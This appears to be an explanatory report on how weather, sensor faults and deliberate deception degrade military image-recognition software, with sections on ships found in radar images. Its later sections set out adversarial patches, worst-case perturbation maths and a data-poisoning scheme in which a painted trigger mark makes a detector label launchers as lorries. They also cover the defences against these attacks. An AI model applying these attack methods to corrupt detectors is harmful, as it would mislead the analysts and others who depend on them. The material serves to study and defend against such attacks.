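*J* is the brightness without haze, *t* the share of light that gets through, and *A* the brightness of the haze itself. Suppose a vehicle of brightness 0.3 stands on ground of brightness 0.5, the haze has brightness 0.8, and a quarter of the light gets through. The camera records 0.675 for the vehicle and 0.725 for the ground. The haze has cut the contrast from 0.20 to 0.05 but has not changed the camera's electronic noise. Software can stretch the contrast back to 0.20, but that also multiplies the noise by four.

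Images taken in the dark are noisier because the number of photons that reach a pixel varies at random by about the square root of its average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has noise of about 1 percent, but with 1/22 of that light the noise rises to nearly 5 percent. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. If a camera passes over the ground at 30 metres per second with an exposure of a hundredth of a second, and its mount does not compensate, the image blurs by the equivalent of 30 centimetres on the ground. Faulty electronics and transmission errors also add noise, such as single pixels that jump to an extreme value. *SenseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge the quality of satellite and aerial images, distinguishes seven kinds of noise.

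A narrow data link forces a drone to discard most of what its camera records. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second takes about 1,500 megabits per second, so a link of 5 megabits per second requires compression by a factor of 300. Video encoders achieve much of this by dropping fine texture and faint edges. Viewers hardly miss these details in a film, but they may make up most of the image of a distant vehicle. Many encoders also send a complete frame only occasionally and transmit just the changes in between, so one lost packet can spoil the picture until the next complete frame. Dropped frames mainly affect tracking. A lorry at 15 metres per second moves 30 metres during a two-second gap, far enough for the software to attach its track to another lorry.

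Interference with satellite navigation can put a correctly detected vehicle in the wrong place on the map, even when the image is sharp. Software calculates the vehicle's coordinates from the aircraft's position, the camera's direction and the distance. When jamming blocks the satellite signals, the aircraft may have to rely on motion sensors, whose error grows with time. If the aircraft's calculated position is off by 300 metres, every detection shifts by the same 300 metres. An opponent can cause the same error by broadcasting false navigation signals. The detector's confidence score does not change, because it is based only on the image.

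### How many pixels does an object need?

Resolution limits the analysis even in perfect weather. A vehicle 3 metres wide and 7 metres long covers 84 pixels (6 by 14) at 0.5 metres per pixel, but only 21 (3 by 7) at 1 metre per pixel.

In the late 1950s John Johnson, of the US Army's night vision laboratory, measured how much detail people need to detect, recognise or identify a target. As Leachtenauer later described in a paper, Johnson showed observers military targets through electro-optical viewing devices and increased the distance until they could barely detect a target, recognise its type (a tank rather than a truck) or identify the model (an M-48 tank). He then placed a pattern of bars in the same view and made the bars finer until the observers could only just resolve them. The measure of detail required was the number of line pairs, each one dark and one light bar, that fit across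 the target's smaller dimension. For a 50 percent chance of success, the Johnson criteria are 1 line pair for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. A line pair needs at least two pixels.

*Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018), a paper on planning surveillance systems, gives the usual formula for other amounts of detail:

Probability of success = (*n* ÷ *n*₅₀)^*x* ÷ (1 + (*n* ÷ *n*₅₀)^*x*), where *x* = 2.7 + 0.7 × (*n* ÷ *n*₅₀)

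Here *n* is the number of line pairs across the object and *n*₅₀ the number that gives a 50 percent chance. For the vehicle 3 metres wide, the results are:

| Metres per pixel | Pixels across | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | over 99% | 82% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 6 | over 99% | 28% | 9% |
| 1 | 3 | 82% | 5% | 2% |

Haze has much the same effect as coarser pixels. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) applies the same kind of formula to thermal cameras. It first calculates how many line pairs the camera can resolve on the target from the temperature difference, the range and the loss of heat radiation in the air.

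The criteria have known faults even for human observers. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) calls them "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest pattern an observer can resolve. Two cameras with the same resolution limit therefore get the same prediction, even if one shows coarser detail much more clearly.

The order of the three tasks also applies to neural networks, but the numbers do not. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) tested 14 input resolutions. Its detection method looks for changes against a fixed background and works on targets a few pixels across, but naming the species takes more pixels. According to the study, air turbulence also limits the visible detail, and a larger lens cannot overcome that limit. By the study's formula, doubling the distance roughly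 triples the size of the smallest visible detail if the turbulence is even along the path.

Shrinking an image to fit a network can also remove detail that the camera captured. Many networks accept only images of a fixed size, and reducing a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 turns a 12-pixel vehicle into a 3-pixel one. Engineers avoid this by cutting large images into tiles. A network may also do badly on vehicles smaller than any in its training images, so engineers have to measure its accuracy at each object size instead of estimating it from Johnson's table.

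### What corruption benchmarks have found

Researchers measure the effect of poor images by adding artificial distortion to clean, labelled images in graded steps and running the same detector on each version. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) does this for high-resolution optical images taken from above, with 12 distortions at five levels of severity. It scores detection from 0 to 100 by mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over all levels of recall and all classes, so the score does not depend on one threshold. Eight models scored between 60 and 71 on clean images and lost 5.5 to 8.5 points on average when the images were distorted. One of them, ScaleMAE, fell from 70.2 to about 66 under cloud or haze, 63.1 under motion blur and 62.5 under compression. It fell furthest, to 53.1, when the scale of the image changed, as it does when an aircraft changes altitude.

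The type of model mattered less for detection than for other tasks. When classifying whole scenes, models trained to match images with captions lost much less performance than models trained to fill in hidden parts of images, but in detection the two groups lost similar amounts. Larger caption-trained models lost slightly more than smaller ones but still scored much higher, with one pair at 64.0 and 54.9. Li, Tao and colleagues also shifted images sideways to imitate navigation errors, and this reduced performance the least. That test did not check the vehicle's position on a map, so it shows only that a detector can find a vehicle in a shifted image.

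Averaging over light and severe distortions can make the losses look mild. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) reports each condition separately for three detectors that search drone images for people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, from a high school in Texas, published their code and all their results. They used nine distortions at three levels and set each detector's threshold beforehand on clear images, as a unit in the field would have to. The table shows recall at the highest distortion level on SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes.

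| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Rain | 77.8% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Sun glare on water | 62.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| Motion blur | 39.8% | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| Smoke | 30.3% | 31.9% | 39.1% |
| Dust | 16.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In light like a dim dusk, about 1/22 of the original level, none of the detectors found any of the 1,097 people. A lower confidence threshold would not have helped, because mAP was also close to zero. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night images, it found 2 of 759 people. Those images showed city streets, unlike the training scenes, and this difference probably explains part of the failure.

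No detector did best in every condition. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, handled dust and milder darkness best, while YOLOv11 did best in smoke and blur. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found a similar decline in four current detectors on ordinary photographs. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark of camouflaged objects, the performance of two models dropped sharply between the third and fourth levels of blur. *WiSE-OD* (2025) found that loss of contrast hurt infrared detectors more than most other distortions did, because infrared images have little contrast to begin with.

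Severity levels are not comparable between benchmarks, or even between datasets in the same benchmark. At the highest level of rain, YOLOv11 found 85.5 percent of people on SARD but 5.6 percent on HERIDAL, a set of much larger wilderness images. The program that added the rain scaled the streaks to the size of the image, so on HERIDAL they were several times longer relative to the people. Smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, but dust harmed detection far more. These benchmarks also apply one distortion at a time, whereas video from a drone at dusk may be dark, blurred and compressed at once.

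Most errors in *AegisBench* were missed people. The remaining bounding boxes were mostly in the right place, so an operator would usually see either a correct detection or none. Glare was an exception, raising Faster R-CNN's false detections from 33 to 655.

### Do several sensors solve the problem?

Adding a second sensor is an obvious remedy, since radar works through cloud and thermal cameras work at night. If two sensors each miss 10 percent of objects and their errors are independent, both miss the same object 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they share a cause and miss exactly the same objects, they jointly miss 10 percent. Between these cases,

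Joint misses = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂ × (1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 percent.

Weather correlates the errors of sensors that otherwise fail independently. Suppose two cameras each miss 2 percent of vehicles in clear air and 82 percent in dust, and dust blows one day in ten. Each camera misses 10 percent on average. If their errors are independent on any given day, the pair still misses 6.8 percent of vehicles. Almost all of these misses occur on dusty days, when the pair misses two thirds of the vehicles. A shared mount, power supply, data link or navigation receiver can have the same effect.

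*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports results from paired visible and thermal video of small drones. The thermal detector alone missed about 11 percent of the drones and the visible one about 15 percent. The combined system missed 5.2 percent, about half the thermal detector's rate. If the two detectors' errors had been independent, only 1.6 percent of the drones would have been missed by both. The 5.2 percent figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 between their errors. One difficult condition was thermal crossover, when a drone is as warm as its background. This often happens around sunrise and sunset, when the visible camera also has little light.

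Fusion also affects false alarms. If two sensors err independently, and each misses 10 percent of objects and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of empty images, accepting a detection from either sensor gives 1 percent misses and about 2 percent false alarms. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01 percent but raises misses to 19 percent. The system that Suttorp and colleagues built can detect a drone when only one of its two cameras does. It correctly reported 69 percent of empty frames as empty, compared with 89 percent for the thermal camera alone and 94 percent for the visible-light camera alone, though the test contained few empty frames.

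Adding further sensors brings smaller gains. In *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026), visible and thermal cameras together scored 83.4 mAP, and a third camera that records only changes in brightness raised the score modestly.

### When one sensor fails silently

A detector that combines data from several sensors can depend heavily on one of them without its users knowing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection*, removed the optical image from detectors that combine optical and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The mean average precision (mAP) of one detector, trained only on complete pairs, fell from 87.4 to 15.5, although the radar image was intact. A network that has learned to rely on the optical image may make little use of the radar.

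To reduce this dependence, Zhang and colleagues hid one image or the other during training and added a component that weights each sensor before the network combines them. After these changes, another detector's score with radar alone rose from 17.9 to 31.7 on a dataset with six object classes, and from 19.8 to 79.2 on one with only oil tanks.

A frozen camera that repeats its last frame, or a radar image in the wrong position, is harder to notice than missing data because the picture still looks normal. When the researchers shifted the radar image by 16 pixels without changing its quality, one detector's score fell from 58.2 to 43.2. Among detectors trained with some inputs missing, ordinary fusion did worse than the better single sensor on 21 to 29 percent of images, even when the image pairs were unaltered.

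Most drone detection systems that combine sensors do not explicitly model how reliable each sensor is, according to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026). Researchers have proposed several ways to do so. *M3F-UAV* (2026) uses a separate network to classify each input as normal or failed and excludes the failed ones. Its test simulated camera failure by blacking out the whole image, so it does not show whether the network would detect a frozen frame. The detector in *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (Wu, 2026) compares statistics of the visible and infrared images and combines the images more cautiously when they disagree. It kept 95.0 percent of its accuracy under six artificial degradations, including the loss of one sensor, while simple fusion kept 87.9 percent.

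Mild damage does much less harm. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) blurred one of two images and found that three of its four scores fell by at most slightly more than one point. The fourth fell from 88 to 83 when the infrared image was blurred.

### What image restoration can recover or invent

Restoration software tries to repair an image before the detector analyses it. This can work only if some useful information survives in the image, as it often does. In the mildest darkness on HERIDAL, for example, Faster R-CNN found 45 percent of the people in the same images in which RT-DETR found none. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also retrained their detectors on moderately darkened SARD images, and recall in the deepest darkness rose from zero to between 6 and 19 percent. On the real night images, however, the retrained YOLOv11 found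 only 4 of 759 people, up from 2 before retraining.

To remove haze, software can solve the Koschmieder equation for the original brightness:

*J* = (recorded brightness − *A* × (1 − *t*)) ÷ *t*

This requires good estimates of *A* and *t*, and dividing by *t* amplifies the noise. If only 5 percent of the light gets through, the noise grows twentyfold.

Combining several frames adds real information. Averaging 16 frames of a still scene cuts random noise to a quarter, and small shifts between the frames let software reconstruct detail finer than one pixel. This is harder with a moving vehicle, because the software must first align its image across the frames.

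Enlarging a single image is riskier, because the neural network fills in missing detail from patterns in its training images. If it enlarges the image fourfold in each direction, it turns every pixel into 16. Many different vehicles look the same at three pixels across, so a network trained on many images of launchers may draw a launch tube on a fuel tanker. The detector may then report a launcher with high confidence, and an analyst who sees only the enlarged image cannot tell that the camera never recorded the tube.

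## How can an opponent deceive the analysis?

Unlike weather, which degrades sensor data at random, an opponent can choose the change that does the most damage. An early case is Igloo White, a US Air Force system that began operating in late 1967. It searched for trucks on the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 battery-powered sensors along the trail, in strings of five or six so that at least three in each would survive. Most picked up either sound or ground vibrations. Their signals were too weak to reach the analysts directly, so aircraft circled overhead day and night and relayed them to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available, held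 maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. The analysts used the computers' output to work out a convoy's speed and direction, and strike aircraft could arrive in as little as five minutes.

Wind, thunder, rain and frogs set off false alarms in the sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to fool the chemical sensors that detected people by their sweat and urine. At first, crews on the relay aircraft could listen to the microphones, which gave them a chance to tell a herd of animals from a convoy. The smaller aircraft that took over in 1970 had room only for a pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives no figure for the strikes these tricks attracted.

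US officials disagreed at the time about the results of the bombing. The Seventh Air Force, which controlled the strikes, reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee wrote that most officials took about 30 percent off these figures, and that the latest total far exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took 75 percent off the pilots' claims. These discounts reduce the 20,000 trucks to 14,000 and 5,000 respectively.

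The 75 percent discount was arbitrary. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported from its allies, which makes them plausible but does not prove them. None of these figures measures how well the sensors worked, because they do not separate the trucks that sensors found from those that gunships found with their own equipment. The sensors also left whole routes uncovered. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks drove the length of the trail into South Vietnam without setting off an alert.

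### Where deception acts

An opponent can interfere at four points between the scene and the trained model.

| Where it acts | Example | What the opponent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A net over a launcher, or an inflatable copy in the next field | Control of the ground and some materials |
| Signal | A transmitter that sends a radar false echoes, or a ship that broadcasts a false position | A transmitter and knowledge of the signal |
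| Digital input | Altered pixels in an image on its way to the detector | Access to the data link or computer network |
| Training data | Wrongly labelled images in the training collection | Influence over those who collect or label images |

False emissions exploit the way a sensor calculates position from a signal. Radar, for example, calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. A transmitter that copies the radar pulse and sends it back one microsecond late can make a false object appear 150 metres behind the transmitter.

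Camouflage and decoys cause opposite errors. Camouflage changes the image of a real launcher so that the software misses it, which lowers recall. A decoy looks like a launcher where there is none, which lowers precision. Suppose an area contains 10 launchers and 40 good decoys, and a detector finds 90 percent of each. It reports 45 launchers, of which 9 are real, so its precision is 20 percent. Raising the detection threshold does not help if the decoys score as high as the real launchers.

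### Decoys, tyres and paint in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have set out inflatable and wooden copies of launchers, guns and vehicles as decoys. In 2022 Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had reportedly spotted the copies on video, so this is evidence that decoys deceive people, but it doesn't show whether they deceive software.

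The tyres that Russia laid on its bombers are a better-documented case of hiding objects from software. Satellite images from August 2023 showed a Tu-95 at Engels air base with tyres across its wings and fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and confuse missiles that compare camera images with a stored image, but described the effect as unknown. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the tyres as an example of concealment, saying in remarks quoted by the broadcaster RFE/RL that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

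The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated Moore's remarks as official confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Her remarks also support the claim that tyres affect recognition software, though she gave no error rates and did not say whether the tyres had ever saved a bomber.

Evidence for other measures is weaker. Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. Justin Bronk, an airpower expert at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, thought the likely aim was to divert drones that use simple image recognition, according to RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*. This is an inference about Russia's intent and does not establish that any drone attacked a painting.

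In 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with black-and-white stripes as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Two specialists told RFE/RL that the stripes could work. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, said the trucks no longer resembled the images used to train the software, although a person could easily see through the disguise. Developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain it, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes has already appeared. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that a Russian military channel thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current drone software. Neither the specialists nor the channel offered measurements.

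*How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that its drones' software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. The ministry gave no figures. However, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk of the Ukrainian drone developer Aero Center as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged.

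Matviyuk's estimate is somewhat credible because developers have little reason to understate what such systems can do. But it is one person's remark without test data, and it concerns drones locking on to targets, often from close by, whereas reconnaissance software may search a whole province. It also doesn't show how many of the missed targets the software would have found without camouflage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that combat footage of the Russian Lancet-3 drone shows hits on artillery and rocket launchers but no attacks on camouflaged targets. The footage does not show whether the software failed to find such targets, because armies choose which videos to release.

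### Why small, designed changes can mislead a classifier

Soldiers who paint stripes on a truck are guessing at what will confuse the software. An opponent with a copy of the neural network can calculate it. With *f*, *x*, *y* and ℓ again standing for the model, image, correct label and loss, the opponent looks for

Worst-case loss = maximum of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all changes *δ* in the set Δ

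where *δ* is a change to the image and Δ contains every change the opponent is able to make. Whereas training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, an attack adjusts the image to increase it.

An almost invisible change to an image can have a large effect on the analysis because an image has so many pixels. A simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically changes by about 0.01. If an opponent instead moves each pixel by the same amount in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, all the effects add up and the total changes by 1, a hundred times as much. A person would see almost the same picture in both cases. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly for very small changes.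 A detector can therefore work well on images with ordinary noise and still fail when an opponent designs a fainter change.

Opponents can rarely change individual pixels in an enemy's camera images, but they can print a pattern, called an adversarial patch, and put it on a vehicle. The patch's colours can be as strong as the printer allows, but it covers only a small part of the scene. It also has to work after printing and at distances, angles and light levels that its designers may not know in advance.

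### Printed patterns seen from above

Field tests of such patterns have given contradictory results. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, reported success against a car detector to which they had full access. They designed their patterns on photographs of a street and a car park, then tested them in the same places. They put one type, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the car's roof and laid another, made of strips, around the car. They filmed three cars from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much the roof patterns lowered the detector's average confidence that an object was present.

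| Conditions | Grey car | White car |
|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m, parked in sun | 75% | 72% |
| Street, 40 m, parked in shade | 75% | 80% |
| Street, 40 m, moving, sun and shade | 66% | 71% |
| Car park, 60 m, parked in sun | 49% | 25% |

Sun and shade made little difference on the street. The effect was much weaker in the car park, but the pattern and surroundings also differed there, as did the height, so distance may not be the only reason. Confidence fell by 79 percent for a blue car parked there in the shade. The strips around the cars were less effective than the roof patterns, lowering confidence by 57 percent for the grey car and 25 percent for the white one, although the strips had been more effective when the researchers pasted them into images digitally.

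A drop in confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still be detected after a 25 percent drop, to 0.68, but not after an 80 percent drop, to 0.18. Some of the drop may come from covering the roof with any pattern at all. In the digital tests, random roof patterns lowered confidence by 29 percent on the street and 51 percent in the car park. Du and colleagues did not repeat that comparison with printed patterns.

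Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests with the same type of detector. Its mean average precision fell from 56 to 6 with a designed pattern on the vehicle's roof and to 20 with a random one, so the design accounted for 14 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee concluded that designing patterns with simulated rain, fog and snow did not make them more effective. This holds for confidence scores, but the weather-trained patterns reduced average precision slightly more in all three placements tested. The paper's field results are the measurements by Du and colleagues, so they are not a second confirmation.

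Printed patterns failed in a test led by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep on a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patterns fixed to its roof and others laid along its route. Across 22 video sequences and four versions of the detector, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

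The same patterns had a strong effect when added digitally. With the larger pattern, the average precision of the best of the four detectors fell from 0.71 to 0.02, but its average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. It still found most of the vehicles, but it also reported many objects that were not there. Close-up phone pictures of the prints also produced false detections, so printing alone had not made the patterns ineffective.

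Hartnett and colleagues suspected that the cause was scale. One of the patterns would have covered a square 48 metres wide on the ground at the resolution of the satellite images used to design it, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth was enough to remove its effect. They also tried designing one pattern to work over a range of sizes, but this brought no noticeable improvement. Du and colleagues, by contrast, matched the digital size of their patterns to the printed size and knew roughly where the camera would be.

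An army hiding its vehicles seldom knows how high the next drone will fly. Satellite orbits are predictable, but in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a roof pattern the size of the one Du and colleagues used covers only about four pixels by three. The RAND result also has limits. The researchers trained their detectors cheaply and tested only one method of attack, so a better-funded opponent might do better.

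Later work covers the whole vehicle with a pattern instead of only its roof. *R-PGA* (2026) tested this on a 1:24 scale model car, with about 1,200 photographs for each method. Average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.28. The pattern worked best in normal light, where average precision was 0.18, compared with 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized car, so the test is weak evidence about reconnaissance from the air.

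Viewing angle affects detection even without camouflage. In simulations reported in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), the detector's score for an ordinary car fell from 98 at ground level to 45 when the camera looked down at 60 degrees. The best camouflage reduced the score to almost zero at most angles, but only to 13 at ground level. The tyres, which the camouflage did not cover, remained a strong clue.

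Many of these patterns are also so garish that a human observer would notice them at once. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) therefore restricts the colours to those of ordinary woodland, desert or urban camouflage. The patterns still made several current detectors worse at detecting people. If this works outdoors, the same uniform could hide soldiers from both human observers and software.

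For radar, all the evidence comes from simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) state in *SAIPAS* that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on synthetic aperture radar. They simulated metal reflectors on and near military vehicles and misled one classifier in 69.1 percent of cases. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the classifier but, unlike in earlier simulations, did not know the angle from which the radar would observe the scene. Radar images are hard for people to read, so an attacker has less need to make the reflectors inconspicuous, and an analyst is less likely to notice a wrong label.

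### Do cheap decoys matter more than digital attacks?

Hartnett and colleagues argue that adversarial patterns deserve concern only if they work at least as well as ordinary camouflage and decoys, which are cheaper and require no knowledge of the neural network. They are also sceptical about attacks on the digital input, because an opponent who has broken into the computer network could probably do worse things than alter a few pixels. They make an exception when one organisation collects the images and another analyses them, since someone could alter the images on the way. Armed forces that buy commercial satellite images are in this position.

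The evidence so far mostly suggests that ordinary decoys and camouflage are easier to use than printed patterns designed to fool a detector. Armies already use nets, decoys, tyres and paint, while the best results for printed patterns depended on access to the detector and knowledge of the scene. An opponent who places 40 decoy launchers among 10 real ones does not need to know which software the other side uses, because a decoy that looks identical to a real launcher in the image would fool even a perfect image classifier.

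But the comparison is incomplete. Hartnett and colleagues did not test nets or decoys in the same desert, and the accounts from Ukraine do not give detection rates with and without tyres or stripes. A decoy also misleads the analysis of only one field, whereas a digital attack that corrupts a data feed or training data could affect every image a detector processes. Even if such attacks are rare, one could therefore do more harm than thousands of decoys.

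### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training exposes a network to deception before an opponent does. For each training image, the program first searches for the change that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered image. The aim is

Minimum over *f* of the average of [maximum of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ* in Δ]

If the search takes ten steps per image, each round of training needs about eleven times as much computing as usual. The network also tends to become less accurate on unaltered images. The training protects it only against the kinds of change in Δ, so training against faint noise may give no protection against stripes or tyres. Woo and Lee recommend training on patterns placed where an opponent could really put them, but they did not test this or any other defence.

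Software can also search an image for patches and remove them before detection. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark of such defences, in which locating a patch accurately did not reliably lead the detector to find the object. Developers therefore need to measure detection itself after applying the defence.

Since 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded research on defences through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme. In 2025 it started another programme, SABER, to build a red team for battlefield AI, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* offers its patterns as a tool for such testing.

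Comparing images over time can reveal a vehicle hidden by a printed pattern, because such patterns are fragile. If a small change in scale can cancel the pattern's effect, the vehicle may disappear and reappear as a drone approaches. Software can keep tracking the vehicle through the gaps or pass the doubtful frames to a person. This requires video or repeated images, which take time that a commander may not have. Decoys do not flicker in this way, but observation over several days may expose them. A launcher that never moves and leaves no wheel tracks is suspicious, though an opponent can tow a decoy to a new place at night.

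Using several types of sensor makes deception harder, because a convincing copy then needs the right heat and radar echo as well as the right shape. In the example with 10 launchers and 40 copies, suppose a thermal camera rejects 80 percent of the copies the detector reported and keeps 95 percent of the launchers. About 9 launchers and 7 copies remain, which raises precision from 20 to 54 percent. However, this requires a second sensor over the same field and misses a few more launchers, such as those with cold engines. The opponent can respond by putting a heater in each copy, much as the North Vietnamese used separate tricks against different sensors.

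Controlling the training data helps prevent data poisoning, in which an opponent tampers with that data before a detector enters service. Suppose an opponent gets 100 pictures of launchers with a particular painted mark, all labelled "lorry", into a collection of 10,000 training images. The network may learn to associate the mark with lorries, just as it might learn to associate sand with launchers. It would still recognise unmarked launchers, so testing it on images without the mark would not reveal the problem. The opponent could then hide a launcher in the field by painting the mark on it.

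Developers can record who supplied and labelled each image, restrict who may change the collection, and have a second person check a random sample. If the sample contains 500 of the 10,000 images, the chance that it includes at least one of the 100 false labels is over 99 percent. At a minute per image, this takes one person about a working day. That matters little in peacetime but is a serious delay when a military wants to retrain its models overnight, as the US did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A second check also fails if both people make the same mistake. If an inflatable launcher fools everyone who labels the new images, the network will learn to classify it as a real launcher, even though the opponent never had access to the training data.

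## What is different at sea?

Finding a ship in open water ought to be easier than finding a launcher among trees, because there is almost nothing around the ship that software could mistake for one. The main difficulty is the size of the area to search. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of satellite radar images that covers 43.2 million square kilometres and contains 243,018 ships and fixed structures, or about one for every 180 square kilometres. These objects take up only 0.005 percent of the pixels.

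The background also moves, so the same stretch of water can look smooth one day and rough the next. Many ships broadcast their identity and position, a source of information that analysts rarely have on land, but opponents can falsify these broadcasts. Underwater, light and radio waves fade within a short distance, so reconnaissance there relies mostly on sound.

### Finding ships in radar images

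Much of the public research uses images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, which anyone can download. Each satellite covers most coastal waters every 12 days. The images have a resolution of about 20 metres and a pixel spacing of 10 metres, so a 40-metre ship is about four pixels long. Most vessels in the xView3 collection are shorter than 40 metres.

Metal ships look bright in radar images and calm water looks dark. The standard detection method, called constant false alarm rate (CFAR), compares each pixel with the water around it. One simple version marks a pixel as a possible ship if

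Brightness > *m* + *k* × *s*

where *m* is the average brightness of the surrounding water, *s* is its standard deviation (a measure of how much the brightness varies), and *k* is a number that engineers choose. Waves raise both *m* and *s*, so the threshold rises with them and the number of false alarms stays roughly constant. However, a small boat that stands out on a calm day may fall below the threshold on a windy one.

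An average xView3 image has about 717 million pixels and 245 labelled objects. If one water pixel in a million exceeds the threshold by chance, there will be about 700 false detections, nearly three for every labelled object. CFAR also needs expert tuning for new conditions and does not estimate a ship's length or type. For these reasons, Paolo and colleagues favour neural networks, which can learn to detect ships and estimate their length and type together.

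Some false alarms come from real objects. Rocks, oil platforms, fish cages and wind turbines can produce a bright spot like a ship's. Labellers of the xView3 images were told to recognise wind farms by their regular grid, but were also told that ships sometimes anchor in grids or inside wind farms. Comparing images from different dates helps, because a turbine stays in the same place. Icebergs are harder to rule out this way because they drift.

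Other false alarms come from the radar itself. A very strong reflector, such as a large ship or a harbour crane, can produce a faint copy of itself several kilometres away in the image. Radio transmitters on the ground can add bright streaks. Software can use the radar's settings to predict where the copies will appear and check whether a strong reflector lies at the matching distance.

### Matching ships to their broadcasts

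Once software has found a ship, it can look for a matching broadcast from the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The image and the broadcast rarely come from exactly the same moment, and a ship travelling at 15 knots covers 4.6 kilometres in ten minutes. The radar also puts moving ships in the wrong place, by a distance of approximately

Displacement = *v* × *R* ÷ *V*

where *v* is the ship's speed towards or away from the satellite, *R* the distance between them and *V* the satellite's speed. For a satellite 850 kilometres away and moving at 7.6 kilometres per second, a ship approaching at 5 metres per second appears about 560 metres from its true position.

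Simple matching software uses each ship's last reported course and speed to estimate where it was at the time of the image. Paolo and colleagues instead used a statistical model that calculates how likely each ship is to match each detection, based on AIS records from before and after the image. In a crowded anchorage, several pairings may still be plausible.

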